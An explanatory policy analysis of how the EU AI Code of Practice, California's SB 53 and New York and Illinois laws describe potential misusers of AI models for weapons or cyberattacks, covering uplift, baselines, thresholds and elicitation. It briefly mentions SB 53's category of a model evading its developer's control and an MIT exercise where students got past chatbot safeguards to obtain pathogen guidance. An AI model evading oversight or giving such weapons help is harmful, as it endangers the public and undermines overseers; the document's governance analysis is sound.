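# How AI laws and developers' safety frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model

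## What actor wording is and which documents contain it

Legislators and AI companies have both written rules for cases in which someone uses an AI model to help make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, but they describe that person in different ways. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to motive, with the phrase "malicious actors". California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, describes the quality of the help, with a model giving "expert-level assistance". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has referred in its safety policy to people's schooling, describing them as having a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

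Actor wording is the language in a law or company policy that identifies who might misuse a model. This potential misuser, called a threat actor, may be a person, a group or a state, and may steal a model as well as use it.

The differences matter when deciding whether a company has complied with a law. A company may not have complied if the law specifies an actor and the company tests its model with a different one in mind. If the law doesn't specify an actor, the company chooses one, and that choice can determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

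### Uplift, baseline, threshold and framework

Uplift is how much a model improves an actor's chance of success over what the actor could do without it. Suppose a student working from books and a search engine has one chance in a thousand of producing some chemical agent, and one in fifty with a model's help. The uplift is the gap between those two chances, here a twentyfold rise. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this example.)

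The books and the search engine are the student's baseline, meaning the tools and information an actor is assumed to have without the model. The same model gives a different uplift when the baseline changes. If the student could already consult last year's model, and that alone gave one chance in sixty, the new model adds almost nothing. Legislators sometimes write a baseline into a statute. SB 53, in AGORA's unofficial copy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model adaptable to many tasks).

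A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might promise tighter security and stricter filters once a model can guide a novice through every stage of making a known agent. "Novice" here is an actor tier, a class of misuser that the developer has attached to the threshold. Replacing "novice" with "experienced chemist" would move the threshold, perhaps by several generations of models.

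Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California's legislature noted in the opening findings of SB 53 that these frameworks began as voluntary documents and that not all developers reported consistently. The law requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which must describe how the developer defines its thresholds. A company may therefore have both an older voluntary framework and a compliance document required by law, and the two may describe the actor in different words.

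### Six things an actor description can settle

A full description of a threat actor answers six questions. Few actual descriptions answer all six, which leaves developers room to choose the missing answers.

1. Skill: how much training and practical experience does the actor have in the relevant field? The range runs from none to a career in a weapons programme.
2. Money and equipment: is this someone with a garage and a credit card, someone with the run of a university laboratory, or a government?
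3. Number of people: does the actor work alone, or in a group that can divide up the labour?
4. Intent: does the actor mean to do harm, and on what scale? Some descriptions also take in the careless user who causes an accident.
5. Baseline: what could the actor consult or use without the model? Candidates include the open internet, textbooks, a helpful colleague and older AI models.
6. Known or novel weapon: is the actor reproducing something that already exists, or designing something new? In cyberattacks the equivalent is the difference between exploiting a published software flaw and finding one that nobody has reported.

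The last two questions are more about the surroundings and the task than the person, but they belong on the list because they change the result as much as skill does. The questions also overlap. A rich group can hire a chemist, so a description that specifies the actor's schooling but not the budget limits the actor's skill less than it appears to. The choice of agent affects the baseline, since there may be published literature on a known agent but very little on a novel one.

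The invented description "a lone graduate with a home laboratory who wants to kill many people with a known agent" specifies skill, equipment, number of actors, intent and type of weapon, but not the baseline for comparison. Two evaluators could both accept it and still reach opposite results if one gave the comparison group an internet connection and the other gave it last year's model.

### Why the choice of actor changes the result

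A chemist with ten years' experience of the same class of compounds would succeed at the student's task 60 times in 100 without the model and 61 times with it. Two developers could test this model and both report their results honestly, but respond differently. If one developer's threshold names beginners, it would have to bring in its stronger safeguards because the student's success rate rises twentyfold. The other, whose threshold names specialists, could carry on as before because the chemist's rate rises by only one percentage point.

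The danger a model adds depends partly on how many people of each sort make the attempt, even though the individual chemist is more dangerous than the individual student with or without the model. If a hundred such students tried, the model would raise the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 2. If two such chemists tried, the number would rise from 1.2 to 1.22. On these figures, nearly all of the added danger comes from the beginners, though a specialist's one success might do far more damage than a student's.

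A model can also help a trained chemist a lot while giving a student no help. For example, it might suggest changing a compound in a way that only the chemist could carry out, or would even recognise as useful. A developer that tested the model only with beginners would miss this.

Experiments can show which pattern a given model follows. One method is the human uplift study, in which researchers give the model to some participants but not others and compare how the two groups perform. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such studies among the evaluations that the EU Code calls for (CSET, 2025). These studies still require a choice of actor, because someone has to decide whom to recruit.

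### The legal status of each instrument

At the start of December 2026, the EU AI Act and SB 53 were in force, the New York and Illinois statutes were a month from taking effect, and the EU Code remained voluntary.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Who oversees it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
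| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | No; signatories use it to show compliance with the Act | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, once in force | Same two lines, for models with a New York connection | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027 |
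| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, once in force | Same two lines | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Signed July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |

Europe's approach has two parts, the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The Act is law, and it requires providers of the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" about how to do this, and the Code supplies the detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission begins enforcement a year after the duties start, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

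Signing the Code is optional. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET describes a stronger benefit, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code has complied with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

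In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list, and had said in July 2025 that it would not sign. Some signatories matter more than others for questions of misuse, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

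Outsiders may also have trouble finding a signatory's description of the actor. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, but CSET notes that they need to publish only a summary, and only under limited conditions. The American statutes require large developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety.

The three American statutes have almost the same reach. Each treats a model as a "frontier" model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's cutoff, and each puts its heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but outside all three state laws. A company with less revenue that trains a frontier model must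 still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a framework, so none of the three laws requires it to state its thresholds or the actors that go with them.

California came first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Under the law, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue over violations.

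Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, which is the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it. The framework and transparency-report duties now match those of SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Commentary from 2025 can therefore be out of date. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a New York ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which comes from the version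 before the amendments.

New York's overseer is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's registration portal is already open and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. The centre's reviewers will be among the first people outside the companies with a formal role in reading those frameworks.

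Governor Pritzker signed Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, on the 6th according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) or the 7th according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois adds an outside check. Under the engrossed bill, the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must have a framework from 1 January 2028 and must hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they have complied. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

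No federal statute overrides these state laws. The attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the areas the three statutes cover. The bill may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is reworking it to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one.

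## How the EU Code of Practice describes malicious actors

The EU AI Act sets the duties for dangerous models but does not describe anyone who might misuse them. The Code of Practice adds the term "malicious actors" and leaves each signatory to decide who those people are when it writes its own risk scenarios.

### From the AI Act to Appendix 1.4

The Act's duties depend on the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to things such as public health, security and fundamental rights. The definition doesn't depend on who causes the harm, so a risk can qualify whether the person responsible is a terrorist or a careless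 technician, or even if nobody is misusing the model.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reproduces in full the duties in Article 55(1). Providers' evaluations must include adversarial testing, and their risk assessments must cover the sources of systemic risks. Adversarial testing and the duty to keep models secure both imply an adversary, but the article doesn't describe one.

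Recital 110 of the AI Act comes closer to describing malicious actors. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties.) The recital mentions lowered barriers to entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, an idea that draws on an earlier G7 text, but it doesn't specify whose barriers would be lowered.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) introduces misusers in Appendix 1.4, where it lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The European Commission (2025) hosts the official text of this chapter separately in its online guide to the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that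 the Code is an adequate tool for providers.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) entry covers risks from enabling attacks or accidents. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or making the possible impact significantly greater, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The cyber entry covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks and uses the same wording about barriers and impact. Its examples include automated discovery of software flaws.

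The phrase "barriers to entry" refers to obstacles facing people who can't yet mount an attack, or who would find it very hard. These people need not be amateurs, because lack of knowledge is only one barrier. A working chemist with no supplier for a controlled ingredient also faces one, as does a rich group that can't recruit a biologist. A model that helped any of them overcome their obstacle would fall within the wording.

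The second phrase covers people who are already capable. It applies when a model significantly increases the impact that someone could achieve, and it does not specify who that someone is. A state weapons programme that already makes a nerve agent faces no barrier to entry that a model could lower, but a model that helped it spread the agent over a wider area would still count. So would a model that let an experienced criminal group attack a thousand companies at once instead of ten.

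A signatory that considers only novices has therefore dealt with half of the entry. It would be hard to argue that the word "or" lets it choose one half, because the two phrases follow the words "This includes", and the glossary defines "including", in all its grammatical forms, as introducing the minimum that a term requires. "Or" is more naturally read as meaning that either effect is enough to bring a model within the entry, so a signatory has to look for both.

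### What the entries leave blank

The six questions about an actor produce few answers when applied to the two entries.

| Question | CBRN entry | Cyber entry |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Blank, though the first phrase implies someone whom a barrier holds back | Blank, with the same implication |
| Money and equipment | Blank | Blank |
| Number of people | Blank | Blank |
| Intent | Malicious in the first phrase; accidents also count | Malicious in the first phrase; no mention of accidents |
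| Baseline | Blank: "lowering" and "increasing" need a comparison, but the entry supplies none | Blank, for the same reason |
| Known or novel weapon | No limit: design counts as well as acquisition and use | No limit: finding new flaws counts as well as attacking through them |

The Code of Practice is specific only about malicious actors' intent. Its entries cover every type of weapon, and it leaves the other four questions open. The glossary doesn't define "malicious actors" or "misuse actors", the term used in the rules on testing. It does give the number, experience and budget of the outsiders who might try to steal a model, so a fuller description of malicious actors was possible.

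The Code does not specify what a misuser could already do without the new model, though it contains parts of such a baseline. Signatories must report how test scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", and the Code lists market analyses of other models among its suggested ways of gathering information.

Appendix 2 also lets a signatory compare a new model with an older one, called the "safe reference model". The signatory may treat the new model as similarly safe if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there are no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The reference model may have reached the market before the Code existed, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

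This shortcut can carry over an earlier decision about which actors to consider. If the company considered only amateurs when it cleared the reference model, it may never ask what the new model could do for a specialist. The new model is also exempt from the requirement for independent outside evaluation, which is one chance for someone to raise that question.

### How signatories fill the gaps

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail, and largely leaves the signatory to decide what is appropriate. A misuse scenario needs an actor, so the signatory has to imagine one, but the measure doesn't require it to record that person's training, budget or accomplices.

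In a hypothetical example, one signatory's biological scenario might describe a lone amateur copying a known toxin, while another's describes a funded group with two microbiologists who alter a virus. Both companies would have produced a scenario for the risk, but the rest of their analysis would address different dangers.

The Code comes closest to a checklist for describing an actor in Appendix 1.3.3, which lists sources of systemic risk. One source is the balance between offence and defence, including the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Capacity would cover skill, money and equipment, while motivation covers intent. Number means how many people might attempt misuse, rather than how many work together on one attempt. That figure is still useful, as the earlier example of the hundred students and the two chemists showed.

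Under Measure 2.1, signatories analyse the sources on this list when they search for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. CBRN and cyber offence fall outside that search because Appendix 1.4 automatically includes them among every signatory's systemic risks. A company could therefore argue that it never had to count or characterise malicious actors for the two risks where they matter most. The argument looks weak, because Article 55 requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks and makes no such exception, but the Code could have ruled it out with one cross-reference.

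Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling, in which the signatory traces the pathways that lead from the model to the harm. The signatory must build on its scenarios, use methods that are at least state of the art, and take account of the information it has gathered. Measure 3.1 suggests sources for this information, such as incident databases, published research and interviews with experts. The information could reveal a badly chosen scenario. For example, if past incidents mostly involved people with laboratory training, a company that modelled only untrained people would have trouble explaining why. However, the state-of-the-art standard applies only to the methods, so a company could meet it while modelling the wrong kind of actor.

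Measure 3.4 then requires signatories to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. It's hard to estimate the probability of an attack without assuming how many people would attempt it and how competent they are. However, signatories may give their estimates in words, and a one-word estimate such as "moderate" or "critical", both examples from the Code, can hide these assumptions completely.

The signatory's choice has its most practical effect in Measure 4.1, under which it defines its own systemic risk tiers. These are the levels of risk that it uses to decide whether a model is acceptable. For CBRN and cyber offence they are compulsory, whereas for risks outside the specified four a signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. The tiers must meet three conditions:

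1. They describe what the model can do, and may also take in its tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
2. They are measurable.
3. At least one of them lies beyond what the model has reached.

The second condition encourages a company to name an actor, because nobody can measure whether a model "helps malicious actors" without first deciding whom to recruit for the test. Researchers can check whether it "doubles the success rate of biology graduates with no weapons experience". However, the Code requires only a description in terms of the model's capabilities, so it also permits measurable descriptions that mention no actor, such as "answers 80 per cent of questions on a virology test correctly".

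Besides setting the number, a signatory must describe and justify in its framework how it uses the tiers, and explain how they ensure that each risk is acceptable. To defend the 80 per cent line, it would have to explain what goes wrong at 81, which means describing how somebody would use the model's answers. It must also add a safety margin for such things as flaws in its tests and later improvements in the model.

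Under the third condition, once a model reaches the tier for amateurs, the signatory needs another tier above it, which it could define in terms of specialists or a more destructive weapon.

### Matching an attacker of the company's own choosing

Appendix 3.2 uses the imagined actor to set a minimum standard for how a company tests its model. It covers elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time, or extra training on the task. Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so signatories must at least match the elicitation capabilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".

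That scenario is the one from Measure 2.2, so the reasoning can be circular. The company imagines an attacker, tests the model as hard as that attacker could, and concludes that the model is safe against them. Testers might match the lone amateur just by typing questions into a chat window, but to match the funded group they might have to train the model further on specialist papers and remove its refusals.

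The Code limits the damage from this circularity by also setting a minimum that doesn't depend on the scenario. In the full risk assessment, which a company must complete before it puts a model on the market, every model evaluation must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of drawing too little out of the model. Lighter checks at other points in the model's life are exempt. The company must also report a comparison that includes the risk from the model "fully elicited". A few questions in a chat window wouldn't satisfy either rule, whichever attacker the company imagined. The duty to match misuse actors adds something only when an attacker could get more from the model than the best known techniques can. Few attackers could, and a company focused on amateurs will have left them out.

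A bigger gap is that Appendix 3 has no equivalent rule about what people can do with a model's answers. Elicitation shows what the model can do, but its danger also depends on who is using it. A signatory that runs a human uplift study decides whom to recruit, and its own scenario is the obvious guide. The Code does require "external validity", meaning that test results should be a reliable guide to behaviour outside the test. This would count against using virologists to stand in for amateurs, or the reverse, but it wouldn't settle which of the two the company should study.

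### Limits on the signatory's choice

The glossary is one limit on which scenarios signatories can choose. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A scenario under Measure 2.2 must therefore meet that standard, even if the company finds it inconvenient. Choosing an attacker too incompetent to benefit from any model would fail that test, as would ignoring a well-documented kind of attacker. Two reasonable companies could still choose different scenarios.

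The definition of "state of the art" is more demanding. It means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as working best. The chairs wrote, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. If most of those companies judge biological risk by what a novice could do, then doing so is best practice. But a signatory's framework must be state of the art, so a critic can argue that following the other companies isn't enough.

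Recital (i) of the Code also restricts how a company may interpret "malicious actors". In cases of doubt, signatories should interpret the risk list in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the Act's definition of systemic risk. This rule should apply to "malicious actors" because the term is undefined. A company that ignored experts because there are so few of them would be overlooking severity. One that considered only state programmes might be overlooking probability. A good-faith reading would include whichever actors contribute most to the expected harm, often more than one kind.

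Companies could also base an argument on the same recital. Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a signatory might argue that help older models already gave novices isn't a systemic risk from its new one. That would make last year's models the baseline, although the CBRN entry mentions no baseline. However, Appendix 1.4 puts CBRN on every signatory's list regardless, and recital (i) also calls for interpreting the Code with its purpose in mind. The wording alone doesn't settle how the AI Office would resolve this.

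The Code states that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, although CSET described a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow it. A company with an implausible actor in its scenarios therefore couldn't rely on its signature alone to show that it complies.

The AI Office is well placed to notice when a company's risk modelling assumes an implausible malicious actor. Measure 7.3 requires each model report to describe the results of the risk modelling and any information relevant to understanding them. The report must also include the risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results, a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the report could usually work out which actor the company had in mind, even if the company never described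 one. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

Signatories normally submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but they may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, they must provide an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the modelling and test results from Measure 7.3. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion for up to three weeks before it sees the supporting evidence.

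Under Measure 10.2, signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report needs only a high-level description of the risk results and the safeguards, so it could leave out the malicious actor even if the company had one in mind.

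Outside researchers may test misuse scenarios that the company did not. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them or, in most cases, delay publication for more than 30 business days. The evaluators do not have to adopt the company's scenario, so they could test the model with specialists where the company had used amateurs, and publish how the results differed.

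### What changed between the drafts

Three public drafts preceded the final text of July 2025, and none of their CBRN or cyber entries named novices, experts or non-state actors. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced "malicious actors", and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) added the phrase about increased impact.

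| Version | CBRN entry | Cyber entry |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Weapons attacks; no actor and no mention of barriers | Offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting flaws; no actor |
| Second draft | Adds lower barriers for "malicious actors" | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks; no actor |
| Third draft | Adds accidents and increased impact | Still no actor |
| Final text | Increased impact must be "significant"; adds release, distribution and related materials | Adds "malicious actors" and significantly increased impact |

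The first draft described actors in the most detail, in a separate list of the features of systemic risks. The list included the "actor(s) driving the risk", with the options of state, group, individual, autonomous AI agent or none. It also distinguished intentional from unintentional risks and precedented from unprecedented ones. These options correspond roughly to three of the six questions: how many people, with what intent, and whether the weapon is new. Signatories agreed only that these features were particularly relevant and didn't have to choose an actor for each risk. Still, a company working through the list would have had to think about states as well as individuals. The second draft dropped the list, and the drafters' note on their changes to that part gives no reason.

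The second draft had another rule that might have mattered more. It asked companies, where possible, to define their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". One company's novice tier and another's expert tier would be hard to place on the same scale, so the rule would have pushed companies towards a common set of actors. The drafters removed it from the third draft, explaining that it contradicted signatories' flexibility to define tiers in different ways. This deletion did more than any other to leave the choice of actor with the developer.

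The third draft mentioned experts and states in its examples. One sample tier described a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of "well-resourced, state-level cyber organisations". A sample risk finding described a model that enables "an expert" to develop a new threat. The drafters warned that the sample tiers showed only how a tier is structured and that they didn't necessarily endorse the content. The final text includes neither example.

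The third draft also required signatories to write at least one scenario for each risk, taking account of foreseeable misuse "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful", and to set out in each scenario the pathways to harm and the sources of the risk. Companies would therefore have had to consider careless users as well as malicious ones. The final Measure 2.2 is a single sentence about "appropriate" scenarios. The glossary's definition of that word may restore some of the lost content, but companies now have to infer it.

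The rules on elicitation became stricter in some respects and looser in others between drafts. The first draft required testers to draw out a model's full capabilities. The second added the idea that elicitation should match what misusers could realistically achieve. For the most severe risks, it also required companies to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects. That effort requirement was unrelated to the attacker's ability, and the third draft dropped it as unsuited to many providers. The third draft also noted that some misusers wouldn't be able to get the most out of a model, which would have let a company justify lighter testing by assuming a weaker attacker. The final text omits that remark and requires elicitation to at least match the attacker's ability, so it is stricter than the third draft on this point.

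Publication requirements weakened over the same period. According to the drafters' notes, the second draft required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and model reports. The third draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate risk, and the final text requires only a summary in those cases.

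## How California, New York and Illinois describe dangerous assistance

The central definition in California's SB 53 covers the help a model gives, which must be "expert-level", and the harm that must result. It does not describe the misuser at all, whereas the EU Code describes little about the misuser beyond a "malicious" motive. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition, so most of what follows about its wording applies in all three states.

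### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in one long sentence, which AGORA reproduces. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

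1. Weapons help: it gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. Autonomous crime: with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. Evasion: it evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". On an ordinary reading of "foreseeable", a developer can't ignore a kind of misuser just because none has appeared yet, but it could leave out one that nobody had reason to expect. "Material" excludes trivial risks but sets no numerical threshold, so lawyers could easily disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths is material.

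The phrase "materially contribute" means that the model needn't be the main cause. The risk can still count even if someone else decides to build the weapon. But the actor still matters, because a developer can't judge whether the help is material without some idea of who is getting it. If the student in the earlier invented example killed people, it would be hard to deny that the model had contributed, because it had made success twenty times as likely. The experienced chemist would have been almost as likely to succeed without it.

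The definition excludes people who misuse a model to cause harm on a smaller scale. It does not cover someone who plans to poison one person, or an attack that injures exactly 50 people. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

Harms from separate incidents aren't counted together either. If a model helped 200 unconnected people poison one victim each, no single incident would be large enough to qualify. The statute doesn't define "incident", so a computer worm that spread through a thousand companies could count as one incident or a thousand.

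The people in the definition are the victims, the developer, the user whose control a model might evade, and the hypothetical human who might have committed the same crime. None of them is an attacker. The word "malicious" appears only in the statute's opening findings, which explain why the legislature acted but create no duties. They mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The part of the definition about weapons doesn't require bad intent, so it could cover a careless person who releases a weapon by accident.

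The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a federal laboratory could lawfully use a model in weapons research without creating such a risk. The definition has no similar exclusion for foreign governments.

### Two readings of "expert-level assistance"

SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level" assistance. The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help advanced enough to be useful to someone who already knows the field. An expert-level translation, for example, is one that an expert could have produced, while an expert-level ski run is meant for experts.

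The choice matters for the model that helps the student a great deal and the chemist hardly at all. Its help probably counts if the expert is the person who gives the help, because the student is getting guidance that a trained chemist could offer, but it doesn't count if the expert is the person who receives it, because the chemist learns nothing useful. If a model suggested changing a compound in a way that only the chemist could carry out, its help would count either way, since an expert colleague might have suggested the same thing.

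If California's law means help given to an expert, it would also specify who the user is, and developers whose thresholds name novices would be assessing help to the wrong people. If it means the kind of help an expert could give, the law sets a standard for the help, and the recipient can be anyone.

The legislative record suggests that the expert is the person whom the model replaces as the giver of help. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that each of the three routes once "would have required expert-level knowledge". The committee contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide "a user" in making a previously unknown pathogen. It didn't suggest that the user had any training.

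Elsewhere in the analysis, the Assembly committee expressed concern about "untrained malicious actors". It cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to see whether people without specialist training could get help in creating a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to synthesise them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. Nobody tried to make a pathogen, so the exercise is weak evidence that an amateur would succeed, but it is better evidence of what the legislators had in mind. If the statute covered only help useful to experts, it would miss the danger the committee described.

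SB 53 excludes publicly accessible information, which includes much of what a beginner needs to learn. What remains is more likely to interest a specialist, and this is some reason to read the law as describing help given to experts. But a model can help in ways that go beyond public information, such as working out why a particular experiment failed, and a beginner may need that help more than a specialist does.

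Commentators have mostly compared the statutes with each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) marks California's and New York's as identical. These comparisons show that one interpretation should work for all three states, but they don't help determine which interpretation is correct.

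"Expert" is better read as describing the giver of the assistance than the recipient. The ordinary meaning of the words and the committee's explanation both support this reading. Legislators could have written "assistance to experts" if they had wanted to cover only help given to experts.

Even so, the phrase leaves out help that is below expert level but could still be dangerous. Beginners often fail for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing how to keep a sample sterile, and a model with a laboratory technician's competence might help them solve the problem. A developer whose threshold depends on whether novices succeed would count that help, so on this point a company's novice tier can be stricter than the law.

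The statute also doesn't specify how much expertise an expert must have. Most people would call both a recent chemistry PhD and someone who spent 20 years in a weapons programme experts, but the two would give very different help.

A developer can test the "expert-level" part of this wording without deciding who might misuse the model. It could give a model and a group of virologists the same laboratory problems and compare their answers. The test would not show whether anyone could use the model's help to harm more than 50 people. To assess that, the developer would still have to imagine or recruit a user.

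### Publicly accessible information as a baseline

Unlike the Code's CBRN entry, SB 53 provides a partial baseline. After Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, a working group he had commissioned recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines posed. The Assembly committee presented SB 53's definition as a response to that recommendation. Legislators added the exclusion for public information in later amendments that addressed objections from the bill's opponents.

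The exclusion applies to information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Textbooks, journals and public websites therefore qualify as sources. A helpful colleague or a private archive does not, because neither is public. Older chatbots and free downloadable models don't qualify either, because they are foundation models. A narrow tool for designing proteins might qualify, because the statute defines a foundation model as one with broad training data and general-purpose output.

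Leaving out other foundation models makes a large difference in the student's case. The new model added almost nothing when the baseline included last year's model, but California's exclusion doesn't allow that comparison, so the full twentyfold rise counts. A developer also can't rely on this exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers. Under the EU Code, a company could at least try either argument.

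In another respect, the baseline favours developers. The statute doesn't specify to whom the information must be accessible, so the exclusion may cover information that many novices couldn't find themselves. Suppose a model explains to a beginner a method from an obscure public paper that a specialist could find in an afternoon but the beginner would never find. On a strict reading, the exclusion applies because the paper is public.

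The scope of the exclusion would depend largely on the words "substantially similar form". A model that copies a paragraph from a textbook is plainly giving the information in a similar form, but one that arranges facts from 50 papers into one procedure has produced something that no single source contains. The committee's contrast with search engines suggests that legislators were worried about this sort of synthesis, so it should fall outside the exclusion. A developer could reply that each fact was already public, and the definition doesn't directly address that argument.

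The exclusion could also guide the design of a human uplift study. A developer that wanted its study to match SB 53 would give the comparison group access to the internet and a library, but no general-purpose AI model. The statute doesn't require such a study or specify whether the participants should be students or chemists.

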